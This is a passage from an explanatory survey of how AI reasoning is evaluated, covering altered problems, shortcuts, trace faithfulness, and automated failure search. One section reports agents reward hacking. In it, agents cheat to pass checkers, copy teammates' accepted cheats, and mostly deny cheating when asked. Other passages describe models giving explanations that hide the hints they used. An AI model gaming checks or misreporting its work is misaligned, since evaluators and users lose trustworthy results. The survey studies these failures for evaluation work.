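Studdiford and Lupyan then took a small model, gemma-4-12b, and switched off some of its attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Switching off the heads most sensitive to the particular objects in a scenario made the model's answers much less like people's. Switching off those most sensitive to abstract relations, such as "north of", had less effect. The researchers conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. However, their evidence about mechanisms comes only from models, and people and models could make the same errors for different reasons. The strongest models also resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that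 people often made.

These results weaken the common argument that a model does not really reason if an irrelevant change of content alters its answer, because people would fail the same test. Researchers can still claim that certain errors are much more common in models, such as answering a riddle as if it still contained a trick that has been removed. The comparison with people matters less to a user who needs the right answer, but it is essential for deciding whether a model can replace a person at some task.

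### Changing the rules

An evaluator can also keep the problem and change the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked models to do familiar tasks under unusual rules, such as adding numbers in base nine. In base ten, 35 + 47 is 82. In base nine it is 83, because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over, and carrying the one gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. GPT-4 was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base ten but much less accurate in base nine. They also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next, to check that the models understood the rule.

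*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and on a version with the same rules but with the actions renamed to unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". The prompt explains what each action does, and the solutions are the same apart from the names. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so these figures don't measure what current models can do.

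Even for those models, the losses do not prove that the models had memorised answers, because an unfamiliar rule can itself be harder to apply. Someone who learned arithmetic in base ten may add in base nine by adding each pair of digits in base ten and then converting the result. This procedure is correct and general, but it doubles the number of steps, so the person would make more mistakes than in base ten.

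Unfamiliar names can also make a problem harder to write out if they are long. Malek and colleagues had models pick the negation of a logical formula, and varied only the names of its parts. On the deepest formulas, DeepSeek-R1 scored 82% when the names were single letters and 68% when they were random strings of 20 characters. Models sometimes shortened the random strings to single letters and then mixed them up. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both kinds of name, so the effect was not consistent across models.

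People also find some versions of a problem harder than others. Studdiford and Lupyan cite experiments in which people who solved one version of a puzzle failed others with the same structure. They also mention that people who can state the rule for even numbers sometimes misjudge 798 as odd. To help tell whether a model lacks the procedure or is just unfamiliar with the new version, an evaluator can let it write more or practise the new rule first. If accuracy recovers, the model could use the procedure but needed more steps or practice.

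### Removing a premise

The problem about Mia's pencils has no answer if it leaves out how many pencils are in a pack. A model that still answers 31 is relying on memory or guessing.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to olympiad mathematics. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems. Mathematicians turn each problem into a template, as in GSM-Symbolic. They also write unanswerable versions by hand, for example by leaving out a premise. On one problem, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 10% when the problem became unanswerable. The smaller Qwen3-8B had the same drop on another problem.

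The organisers chose these individual problems to show that their changes can mislead models, so we cannot infer from them how often models fail this way. All the published accuracies are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, a drop from 100% to 10% is far too large to be chance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 60% to 30% after the organisers added typos could easily be chance.

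A model may also detect that a premise is missing and answer anyway. Competition problems nearly always have an answer, so training on them rewards a model for giving one. An evaluator can test for this by stating in the prompt that some problems may have no solution. If the model then points out the missing premise, it had been following the contest convention that problems have answers.

Participants in the 2026 challenge had to write a program that predicted whether a model that had solved a problem would fail most of the altered versions. The program could use the model's internal activations and token probabilities. In early tests on one model, a simple classifier that used activations was right 58% of the time, and one that used the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

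### How quickly the gap closed on SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. When it was new, its website reported that people could score over 90% while leading models scored under 50%. The reported human score later became 83.7%, and an earlier version of the site listed a score of 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024.

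By June 2026, Claude Fable had the highest SimpleBench score, 81.9%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. The SimpleBench team has since struck out "Still Surpasses" from its headline about human reasoning and frontier models, along with the statement that people outperform every tested model. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's record of the leaderboard on 8 September, lists top scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since then.

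According to Tabbit, the human average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. Even if all nine were equally good at the test, the average would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A model's 2.9-point lead over people and Claude Fable's earlier 1.8-point deficit are therefore both weak evidence of a real difference. The rise from 41.7% to 86.6% is far too large to be due to chance.

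A high score on SimpleBench does not show that a model would pass the altered-riddle test, because looking for a catch helps on many SimpleBench questions. The standard prompt, which Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reproduces, also helps on trick questions because it includes the instruction to pick "the most realistic answer". A model that treats every question as a trick question could do well on SimpleBench and still fail the altered riddle by choosing the door with the hungry lion.

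## Can a correct answer come from a shortcut?

A model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut, such as expecting a trick in every SimpleBench question. Evaluators can expose many shortcuts by changing the test or checking the model's steps, but every check misses some. A method the test's designers didn't intend may also be a good way to solve the problem.

### How shortcuts get into a test

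Some shortcuts rely on a cue, a feature of the question that correlates with the answer. In natural language inference, a model labels a pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers wrote the second sentences for the main datasets of the 2010s, and they often wrote contradictions using words such as "nobody". A model could therefore label many pairs correctly by detecting such words.

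Other shortcuts arise when an easier method than the intended one also gives the correct answer. A picture of a maze does not test visual planning if the model can write the maze out as text and search the text for a route.

A checker that looks only at the final answer may also accept one reached by a method other than the intended one. Suppose a test asks for 16/64 in lowest terms. A student who crosses out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2.

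### Removing part of the question

In a partial-input test, the evaluator withholds information that a solver should need. If accuracy stays well above chance, the rest of the question probably contains a cue to the answer, unless the model has memorised the items. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentences of inference problems. It chose the correct label out of three about 67% of the time on SNLI, a widely used dataset, and 53% of the time on MultiNLI, a more varied one. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

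Once designers know about a cue, they can balance the dataset so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. In an early dataset of questions about pictures, the answer to questions beginning "Do you see a" was "yes" 87% of the time. Goyal and colleagues (2017) added similar pictures for which the same questions had different answers, so a model had to use the picture to answer correctly.

Balancing removes only the cues designers know about, and a partial-input test can miss cues that involve several parts of the question (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019). For example, a model may assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever they share most of their words. Neither sentence contains this cue on its own, so a test that hides one sentence will not reveal it.

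### Setting the cue against the truth

An evaluator can detect a cue of this kind by writing problems in which following it gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this in 2019 with HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. In half the pairs the first sentence implies the second, and in the other half only the overlap in words suggests that it does. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", although it contains every word of that sentence.

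The researchers trained BERT, a leading language model of the time, on MultiNLI, and it scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, it was almost always right when the implication held. When the implication did not hold, BERT was right at most about 20% of the time on each of the three types of overlap, although guessing would have been right half the time.

Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data largely fixed the problem. This suggests that BERT could learn the distinction but had seen too few examples that required it. McCoy, Min and Linzen then trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in random details of training. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their accuracy on HANS pairs that swapped subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. The overlap rule and a better rule both fitted the ordinary training and test problems, so those problems did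 not determine which rule a copy learned.

### Multi-step questions without the direct association

The question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is meant to be solved in two steps. The model should recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the games that year. But it could also answer "United States" because that country's name often appears near hers in the training data.

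The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, January 2026) reports that performance falls by nearly a factor of three once such direct associations are gone, and concludes that much of the models' apparent reasoning ability is illusory. The figure matches an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models can combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step.

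Yang and colleagues built 7,232 questions in which the starting name and the answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which they used as a stand-in for the models' training data. They also tested the models with the name replaced by a phrase such as "the person", and dropped any question that a model could still answer. They then measured how often a model answered the combined question correctly when it knew both separate facts. Averaged over models, this rate was about a third of the rate on a comparison set with the same mix of question types but none of these safeguards.

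The partial-input filter may exaggerate the drop. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 30 correctly, but can also guess 10 of those 30 without the name. The filter removes those 10 questions, so the model's score falls from 30% to 22% (20 out of 90), even if it combined the facts in all 30 cases.

The overall scores also depend heavily on the mix of questions. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the intermediate fact was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. Its overall score was only 7.6% because about 96% of the questions used a year, after the filters removed most of the others. "Illusory" is therefore too strong for the country questions, which the best models usually answered correctly without the direct association.

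Yang and colleagues found further evidence of real two-step reasoning in OLMo 7B, a small model whose training data they could search in full. The model learned both facts needed for 110 questions and answered 13 of those questions correctly at some point in training. For 12 of the 13, it learned the separate facts before the combined answer, even though the starting name and the answer had never appeared together in its training data.

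The factor of three also applies only to answers without written steps. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it combined the facts correctly 92.8% of the time. Today's reasoning models normally write such steps, so the result is weak evidence about their accuracy in ordinary use.

### Mazes solved in text

*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested models on 110 computer-generated pictures of mazes. Without using tools, a model had to decide whether the treasure could be reached and, if so, list the moves of a shortest path. GPT-5.5, tested in April 2026, solved 96% of the 100 core mazes, which were up to 13 squares wide, but only four of ten mazes measuring 20 by 20.

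According to Rodríguez Salgado, the models got their high scores by copying the picture into a text grid and trying out paths in writing, one after another, rather than by planning visually. Claude's visible reasoning traces show this directly. Even when prompted to trace the path by eye and not to make a grid, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one out.

GPT-5.5's traces were not visible, so the evidence for its method is indirect. If it solves mazes by searching the grid in writing, as suspected, it should do worse with reasoning switched off, because it cannot write out the search. With reasoning off, it solved all eight of the nearly empty mazes but only seven of the other 92. With a low reasoning setting, it solved 92 of the full 100. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because visual planning might also take several steps of reasoning.

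Replacing the picture with a correct text grid raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 31% to 90%, so most of its failures came from misreading the picture. Its score on the pictures alone would have made it look much worse at finding routes than it was.

Only two of GPT-5.5's six failures on the largest mazes reached the 8,192-token limit, although Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to a search too long for the token budget. In another, the model classified a reachable treasure as unreachable. In the other three, it gave the correct length of the shortest path but a list of moves that the checker rejected. The checker compared each answer with a stored list of at most 50 shortest paths, so it would reject some correct answers if a maze had more than 50. Replaying the moves would show whether these three answers were wrong.

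The four successes also overstate how well GPT-5.5 finds routes, because three were on mazes with no route. It solved only one of the seven mazes that had a route.

### Is an unintended method a failure?

A text grid is fine for someone who only wants a route. The study's own answer key came from breadth-first search, which checks every square one move from the start, then every square two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. This always finds a shortest path if there is one. A model that writes out a similar search is using a sound method, and GPT-5.5 at its low setting needed only about 1,100 tokens per solved maze.

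The method matters if someone takes the 96% score as evidence of visual planning. The score would then be misleading, because it is little guide to how the models would do on pictures that are hard to turn into a grid, such as a circular maze or a photograph of a garden. Rodríguez Salgado also contrasts the models with people, who are said to trace even a large maze in seconds, but the study did not time any people.

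An unintended method is a clear failure when it gives wrong answers to problems of the kind the test represents. Crossing out digits fails on most fractions, and the overlap rule fails on many ordinary sentences, but searching a grid works on any rectangular maze that the model can copy correctly and search within its token budget. An evaluator should find out where a method stops working before deciding whether it is a shortcut. That decision may differ between users, as it did for models that wrote a program to solve Tower of Hanoi.

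### Checking the steps

Evaluators can also grade the reasoning trace, an approach called process-based evaluation. Nwadike and colleagues propose two standards for a trace. It is valid if each step is correct and the steps are consistent with one another and with the answer. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model actually used.

A trace can be faithful but invalid, as when a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and writes that down. It can also be valid but unfaithful, as when the model recalls the answer 1/4 and then writes "divide both numbers by 16".

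Validity is easier to check. A program can verify arithmetic or a formal proof, and an evaluator can replay an agent's tool calls. For competition mathematics, the public dataset PRM800K contains many human judgements about individual steps. Where no mechanical check exists, graders can follow a written rubric, but Nwadike and colleagues regard this as weaker evidence.

To test faithfulness, an evaluator can change a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. In the Olympics question, she could replace 1984 with 1988 in the trace and let the model continue. If the model uses the written year, it should now answer "South Korea". If it still answers "United States", it may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the false date and corrected it.

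A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. Pan and colleagues describe experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed models' answers. The models then gave plausible explanations that did not mention the order. In experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025), models given the correct answer as a hint often invented a derivation and did not mention the hint.

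A trace may help a model because each extra token gives it another round of computation, whatever the token is. Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that models could solve some complex problems after writing a row of dots in place of reasoning steps. Pan and colleagues add that a model works along many routes at once, while a trace can describe at most one of them.

Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces can be unfaithful but do not think this makes them useless. They cite Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who object that many tests count a trace as unfaithful if it omits something that influenced the answer. A hint can affect the answer through the written steps even if they never mention it. Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to measure faithfulness and train models to improve it. Some training methods have already made answers depend more on the written steps, including on grade-school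 mathematics. However, Pan and colleagues cite work in which models trained this way still gave plausible but unfaithful explanations on complex tasks.

A trace is probably better evidence when the model cannot solve the problem without one. GPT-4o's rise from 7.6% to 92.8% on two-step questions would be hard to explain if writing down the year did not help. When a model can answer just as well without a trace, the written steps may not have contributed to the answer. Comparing accuracy with and without a trace is an easy way to tell these cases apart, though the experiment with dots shows that a gain can come partly from extra computation.

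### Agents that satisfy the checker without doing the task

A program often decides whether an agent has finished its task. If the program checks only some signs of success, the agent may be able to produce those signs without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Unfaithful explanations are less of an obstacle here, because evaluators can inspect a log of the agent's actions as well as its account of why it took them.

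The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private. The table combines the tracker's rates with others from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Cheating rate |
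|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over scenarios also doesn't show where a model cheats, just as a benchmark score doesn't show which problems it gets wrong. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A user could avoid the first model's cheating by not giving it that one kind of task.

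Cheating can greatly inflate benchmark scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited the work of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. When those passes were excluded, the average fell to 26.1%, and cheating had inflated some models' scores up to fivefold. The corrected average may be slightly too low as a measure of ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

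Such corrections can change a ranking. If a model passes 50% of the tasks but cheats in 40% of those passes, it has solved only 30% of the tasks without cheating. Unless someone audited the runs, it would rank above a model that passes 40% and never cheats.

Earlier audits reported much lower rates of cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These rates are not directly comparable with 37.1%, partly because NIST's figure covers all logs, including failed runs, which cannot be false passes.

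The rate of cheating also depends on the instructions. Kouremetis found that telling models not to cheat, with detailed rules and a warning of automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and the prompt increased cheating in four models. The study's 1,518 runs work out at one attempt for each combination of model, task and prompt, so the results for individual models are uncertain.

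Agents can also cheat more often after seeing a teammate cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. Tests of agents working alone may therefore greatly underestimate how often agents cheat when they share their work.

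Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most of them did not admit it when asked. To know how a task was completed, evaluators have to check the log of actions and the finished work, and they should publish the pass rate with and without the runs that involved cheating.

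## How can failures be searched for systematically?

In most of the tests described so far, a researcher suspects a particular weakness, such as relying on overlapping words or recalling famous puzzles, and writes problems to check for it. Finding failures that nobody suspects requires a systematic search.

In a systematic search, the evaluator decides four things in advance: which tests are possible, how many to run, how a checker will recognise a wrong answer, and how to group the results. Grouping turns failure cases (single problems the model got wrong) into failure modes (recurring patterns with a common cause). The evaluator can also tell areas where she found no failures from areas she never tested. Collecting striking errors is not enough. When someone posts a chatbot's advice to walk to the carwash, readers learn that the error is possible, but not how many questions the person tried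 first, whether the model would repeat the error, or which other questions would cause it.

### From checklists to suggested tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method in which testers fill in a table. Each row is a language ability, such as handling negation, and each column is a type of test: simple questions with known answers, changes that should not affect the answer, and changes that should shift it in a known direction. Templates then produce many examples of each test. Three commercial programs that classify text as positive or negative misclassified at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

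In a two-hour experiment with 18 people, those working unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs worth investigating, those with only the list of abilities found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. Most of the benefit apparently came from knowing what to test.

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, had a language model write the tests. Their tool, AdaTest, runs these tests on the target model and shows a person the most likely failures. The person keeps the valid ones and sorts them by topic, and the language model bases its next tests on them. Experts using AdaTest found about five times as many failures per minute as with CheckList. Ribeiro and Lundberg also searched again after each repair, because repairs can overcorrect. After learning not to label neutral statements about immigration as negative, one model began to label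 strongly negative ones as neutral.

### Inside ProbeLLM

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) also automates the person's part. Its program first asks the target model questions from an existing benchmark until it has found several failures, then uses each failure as a starting point for two kinds of search.

The broad search looks for new topics. The program groups the questions asked so far by similarity, picks a typical one from each group, and prompts a language model to write a question unlike any of them. The local search changes details of one question, such as a name or a quantity.

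In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions. It could run Python code and search the web to write a question and find the right answer. The target model then answered, and GPT-5.2 judged whether its response matched the reference answer. Each target model got 100 tests per benchmark.

With so few tests, the program has to choose between returning to a branch that has produced failures and exploring one it has barely tried. It picks the branch with the highest score:

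score = observed failure rate + *b* × √(log *N*(parent) / *N*(child)).

Here *N*(parent) is the number of visits to the question from which the branches grow, *N*(child) is the number of tests in the branch, and log is the natural logarithm. The second term is large for branches with few tests, and *b* sets how much that matters. Suppose the parent has had 12 visits:

| | Branch with 4 failures in 10 tests | Branch with 0 failures in 2 tests |
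|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| √(log 12 / *N*(child)) | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Score if *b* = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Score if *b* = 1 | 0.90 | 1.11 |

The program returns to the first branch if *b* is 0.5 and tries the second if *b* is 1. Trying the second branch is reasonable because two tests are weak evidence. A model that fails 40% of the time on a branch will pass both tests 36% of the time.

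### Grouping failures and finding where they stop

GPT-5.2 writes a description of what went wrong in each failure, because a model can fail two questions on the same topic for different reasons, and grouping by topic would mix these errors. The program then turns each question and its description into an embedding and looks for dense groups of similar failures.

A language model describes each group of failures after seeing a few typical ones and several from the edge of the group. The program pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the target model got right. Suppose the target model answers that there are 18 days from 20 February to 10 March 2024, when the right answer is 19 because 2024 is a leap year. If the nearest success is the same question about 2023, for which 18 is right, the pair suggests that the model has trouble with leap days rather than with counting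 days in general. A nearest success about train timetables would be much less informative.

The failures that ProbeLLM found on Llama 3.1 8B formed 19 groups, while failures on the original benchmarks formed four, with about 240 grouped failures in each set. Many failures joined no group, including 37% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and about half of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The groups also depended on the settings of the grouping algorithm. Huang and colleagues took pairs of failures that were grouped together under at least one setting, and found that these pairs were together under 55% to 82% of settings on average, depending on the target model. They consider this stable, but for the model with the lowest figure, pairs were separated under almost half of the settings on average.

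Another way to group problems is by which models fail them. *FailureScope* (2026) tried this with 18 models and 1,253 hard tasks, and found clearer groups than when it grouped the tasks by their text. The groups were still far from distinct, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 0 means that groups overlap and 1 that they are completely separate. When the researchers shuffled the results, the score was about −0.09. This method needs results from many models, and it does not explain why those models fail.

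A person can also check whether the groups make sense. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes a search for failures in a car's voice-control system built on GPT-5. An expert read 20 tests from each group, identified five types of failure, and judged them all realistic. In one type, the system confirmed a change it had not made.

### Why a search cannot measure how often a model fails

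ProbeLLM's targets got between 31% and 90% of its questions wrong. These are the error rates for four of the 12 models, by the benchmark that supplied the starting questions:

| Target model | MMLU (college subjects) | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | MBPP (Python exercises) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 36% | 31% | 32% | 46% | 40% |
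| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36% | 43% | 46% | 41% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 71% | 90% | 75% | 78% |

The search starts from questions the model got wrong and then runs more tests wherever it finds more failures, so the failure rate of more than half in the table is not an estimate of how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fails on what people ask it. Suppose a model fails half of all questions about leap years and 2% of other questions, and leap years come up in 1% of ordinary use. The model fails about 2.5% of the time in ordinary use, but a search that uses 80 of its 100 tests on leap years will find a failure rate of about 40%.

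The error rate also depends on which model writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error rate of 31% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did. On questions generated from MBPP, its rate rose from 20% to 71%. GPT-5.2's error rate was about the same as Gemini's on Claude's questions, at 32%, but 10 points lower on Llama's, so the search cannot reliably rank models either.

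Finding failures and estimating how common they are require different ways of allocating a limited number of runs. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline-service scenarios. They scored each failure from 1 point, for a failed lookup, to 5 points, for a failure in a scenario with an irreversible action. With a limit of 50 runs, a rule that favoured scenarios where the agent was likely to fail badly found 86% of the points that a perfect search could have found, while trying the scenarios in turn found 25%.

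The adaptive rule scored 215 points. Each failure earns at most 5, so at least 43 of its 50 runs (86%) failed. That is much higher than the agent's overall failure rate, because 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed in any run. The rule also earns points each time the same scenario fails, so it can score well by repeating failures it has already found instead of finding new ones.

To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator needs a random sample of the tasks people give the model. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note that running more tasks with fewer attempts at each can be the best way to estimate average accuracy.

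### Training a model to ask hard questions

ProbeLLM's question writer does not itself learn during the search. In April 2026, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, used reinforcement learning to train one for models that answer questions about images. This questioner sees a photograph and asks two questions, the target answers them, and a third model checks both the questions and the answers. Apart from scaling factors, the reward for a question is

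reward = diversity × valid × wrong − (1 − valid),

where *valid* is 1 if the question is clear and answerable from the image, and *wrong* is 1 if the target's answer is incorrect. The diversity term is the sum of two numbers. One is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier failure on the same image. The other is 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is how often the question's first two words have already occurred in the program's record. If the similarity is 0.7 and *c* is 9, a successful question earns 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If they are 0.95 and 99, it earns only 0.06.

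On 1,000 photographs, a small Qwen model got 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions wrong, compared with 39.9% of those from the best method that did not use reinforcement learning. The trained questioner's questions tested 126 distinct skills, such as reading signs or comparing parts of an object, compared with 109 for the baseline that covered the most skills. These counts include every skill tested, whether or not the model failed at it.

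When the researchers removed the diversity term, the failure rate rose to 66.7%. The questioner had learned to repeat a few templates, such as questions beginning "How many", and the number of skills fell to 108. This search was therefore one of the least informative, even though it had the highest failure rate.

Some of the failures may also be mistakes by the checker. Human annotators agreed with 75% of 1,200 automatic verdicts on whether the target had failed. Jain and colleagues report that their human study supports the advantage over the other methods. But the later questions are elaborate, such as one that asks for the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Without human scores on the same questions, we can't tell how many failures come from questions that would also confuse people.

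### More failures, but no new kind

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (October 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues searched for new ways of rewording a question that would make Qwen3-32B get it wrong. They started with 241 MMLU questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly. A language model reworded each question, an automatic screen removed versions that changed the meaning, and the program kept the four riskiest versions. It repeated this for three rounds, each time rewording the versions it had kept.

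The risk score came from the model's internal activations and its confidence in the right answer to the original question. The program never used the model's answers to the reworded questions, which the researchers examined only after finalising their selection. The model failed 12.6% of the versions kept at the start, 20.0% of those kept at the end, and 2.5% of a comparison set with low risk scores.

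Before looking at the answers, Hu and colleagues had also grouped the rewordings by type of change, hoping to find a rule that would work on other questions. None of the 12 groups produced such a rule. Most depended on the content of particular questions or mixed several changes, such as using synonyms and switching from active to passive. The researchers write that the failures may occur across types of wording, but that the question writer or the grouping may also have missed a pattern.

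Another of their experiments suggests why a rule based on wording alone would be hard to find. They presented reworded questions with the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure with at least one order, 28 did so with only one, and none did so with all four. The failures therefore depended on the combination of wording and option order.

### False failures and missed ones

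A search that favours failures also favours questions with wrong reference answers, because correct answers to them are marked as failures. In a human audit of ProbeLLM, 93.6% of the reference answers were correct. If the other 6.4% are wrong and the target model answers those questions correctly, 100 tests will produce about six false failures. That would be more than one in six of the 36 failures recorded for GPT-oss-20b on MMLU, but about one in 13 of the 86 for Llama 3.1 8B. Wrong reference answers therefore distort the results most for strong models. Local search can make this worse by writing variants of a faulty question that repeat the same mistake.

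The annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict in every case they checked. This shows that GPT-5.2 can reliably compare an answer with the reference, but not that the reference is right.

Real failures can go unnoticed if the question writer and the target make the same factual error. For example, if both wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year, the writer will store a wrong reference answer, and the checker will accept the same answer from the target. Running code or searching the web can catch this, but only if the writer uses those tools on that question. The writer may also never produce the kinds of question on which both models fail. Using writers from several model families reduces both risks. Hu and colleagues used a single model both to write and to review a set of reworded questions, separate from those in their search, so it could have approved its own misreadings.

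Some failures disappear when the model tries again. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) treated a word as one the model could not produce only if the model failed in all 21 attempts. Twenty further attempts still recovered 11.2% of the missed words in English and 4.5% in Chinese. An evaluator who asks each question only once will record many more such failures. Before describing a pattern, the evaluator should repeat each failed question several times and record how often the model fails.

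### Confirming a failure mode on fresh problems

The failures that suggested a failure mode are poor evidence for it, because the search selected them for being failures. In a theoretical argument, the ProbeLLM paper counts a mode as confirmed once the local search finds at least one more failure near the first. This requirement is very weak, because a model that fails 10% of questions at random would fail at least one of 20 variants 88% of the time.

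*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a later system for agents, sets a higher standard by first checking that each test is fair. A reference solution must pass, doing nothing must fail, and a separate reviewing agent looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. This review caught invalid tests that had passed the other checks.

When an agent fails, a language model proposes the cause and the condition that triggers it. The system then builds new tasks that keep the trigger but change the setting. For example, an agent may total the figures in a spreadsheet and stop without saving the report it was asked for. A new task could ask it to query a database and save the result in another format. If the agent gets the result but doesn't try to save it, the error has recurred. A failed attempt to save it would be a different error.

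The verdict depends on how many of the new tasks reproduce the error:

| Result on the new tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Recurs in at least two thirds of three or more tasks | Behaviour of the agent |
| Recurs in some, but fewer than two thirds | Weak evidence |
| Recurs in none of three or more | Specific to the original task |
| Fewer than three tasks completed | Unverified |

The agent attempts each task three times, and a task counts if the error recurs in at least one attempt. If an agent fails to save in 20% of its runs, independently each time, it will do so at least once on 49% of tasks. With three tasks, it will meet the two-thirds threshold about 48% of the time. An error can therefore be classed as "behaviour of the agent" even if the agent avoids it in most runs.

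Huang and colleagues ran ProbeAgent on 22 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act. They collected 1,244 failures and generated 536 descriptions of failure modes, about one for every 2.3 failures. One description, based on eight failures, covers agents that transfer a customer to a human and then skip the remaining steps. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. Most descriptions therefore fit the errors, but many rest on too few cases to establish a pattern.

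If every new task contains the trigger, the evaluator also cannot tell whether the trigger causes the error. An agent that randomly forgets to save will do so with or without the supposed trigger. Once she has settled on the description, the evaluator can test this by writing matched problems that lack the trigger. For the leap-year example, she could write 40 new questions about periods that include 29 February and 40 similar ones about periods that do not. If the model gets 18 of the first set and 3 of the second wrong, the difference is 37.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, so leap days very probably matter. If it gets 18 wrong in each set, it has trouble counting days in general, and the proposed description was too narrow.

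## How often do models fail problems they can solve?

A model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong on the next attempt, because it normally picks each token partly at random. The best models of late 2026 are rarely this inconsistent on short, easy problems. Most of their errors there come from a few problems that they usually get wrong. Weaker models get many more problems right on some attempts and wrong on others.

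### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Evaluators use both pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. With a single attempt, both equal ordinary accuracy.

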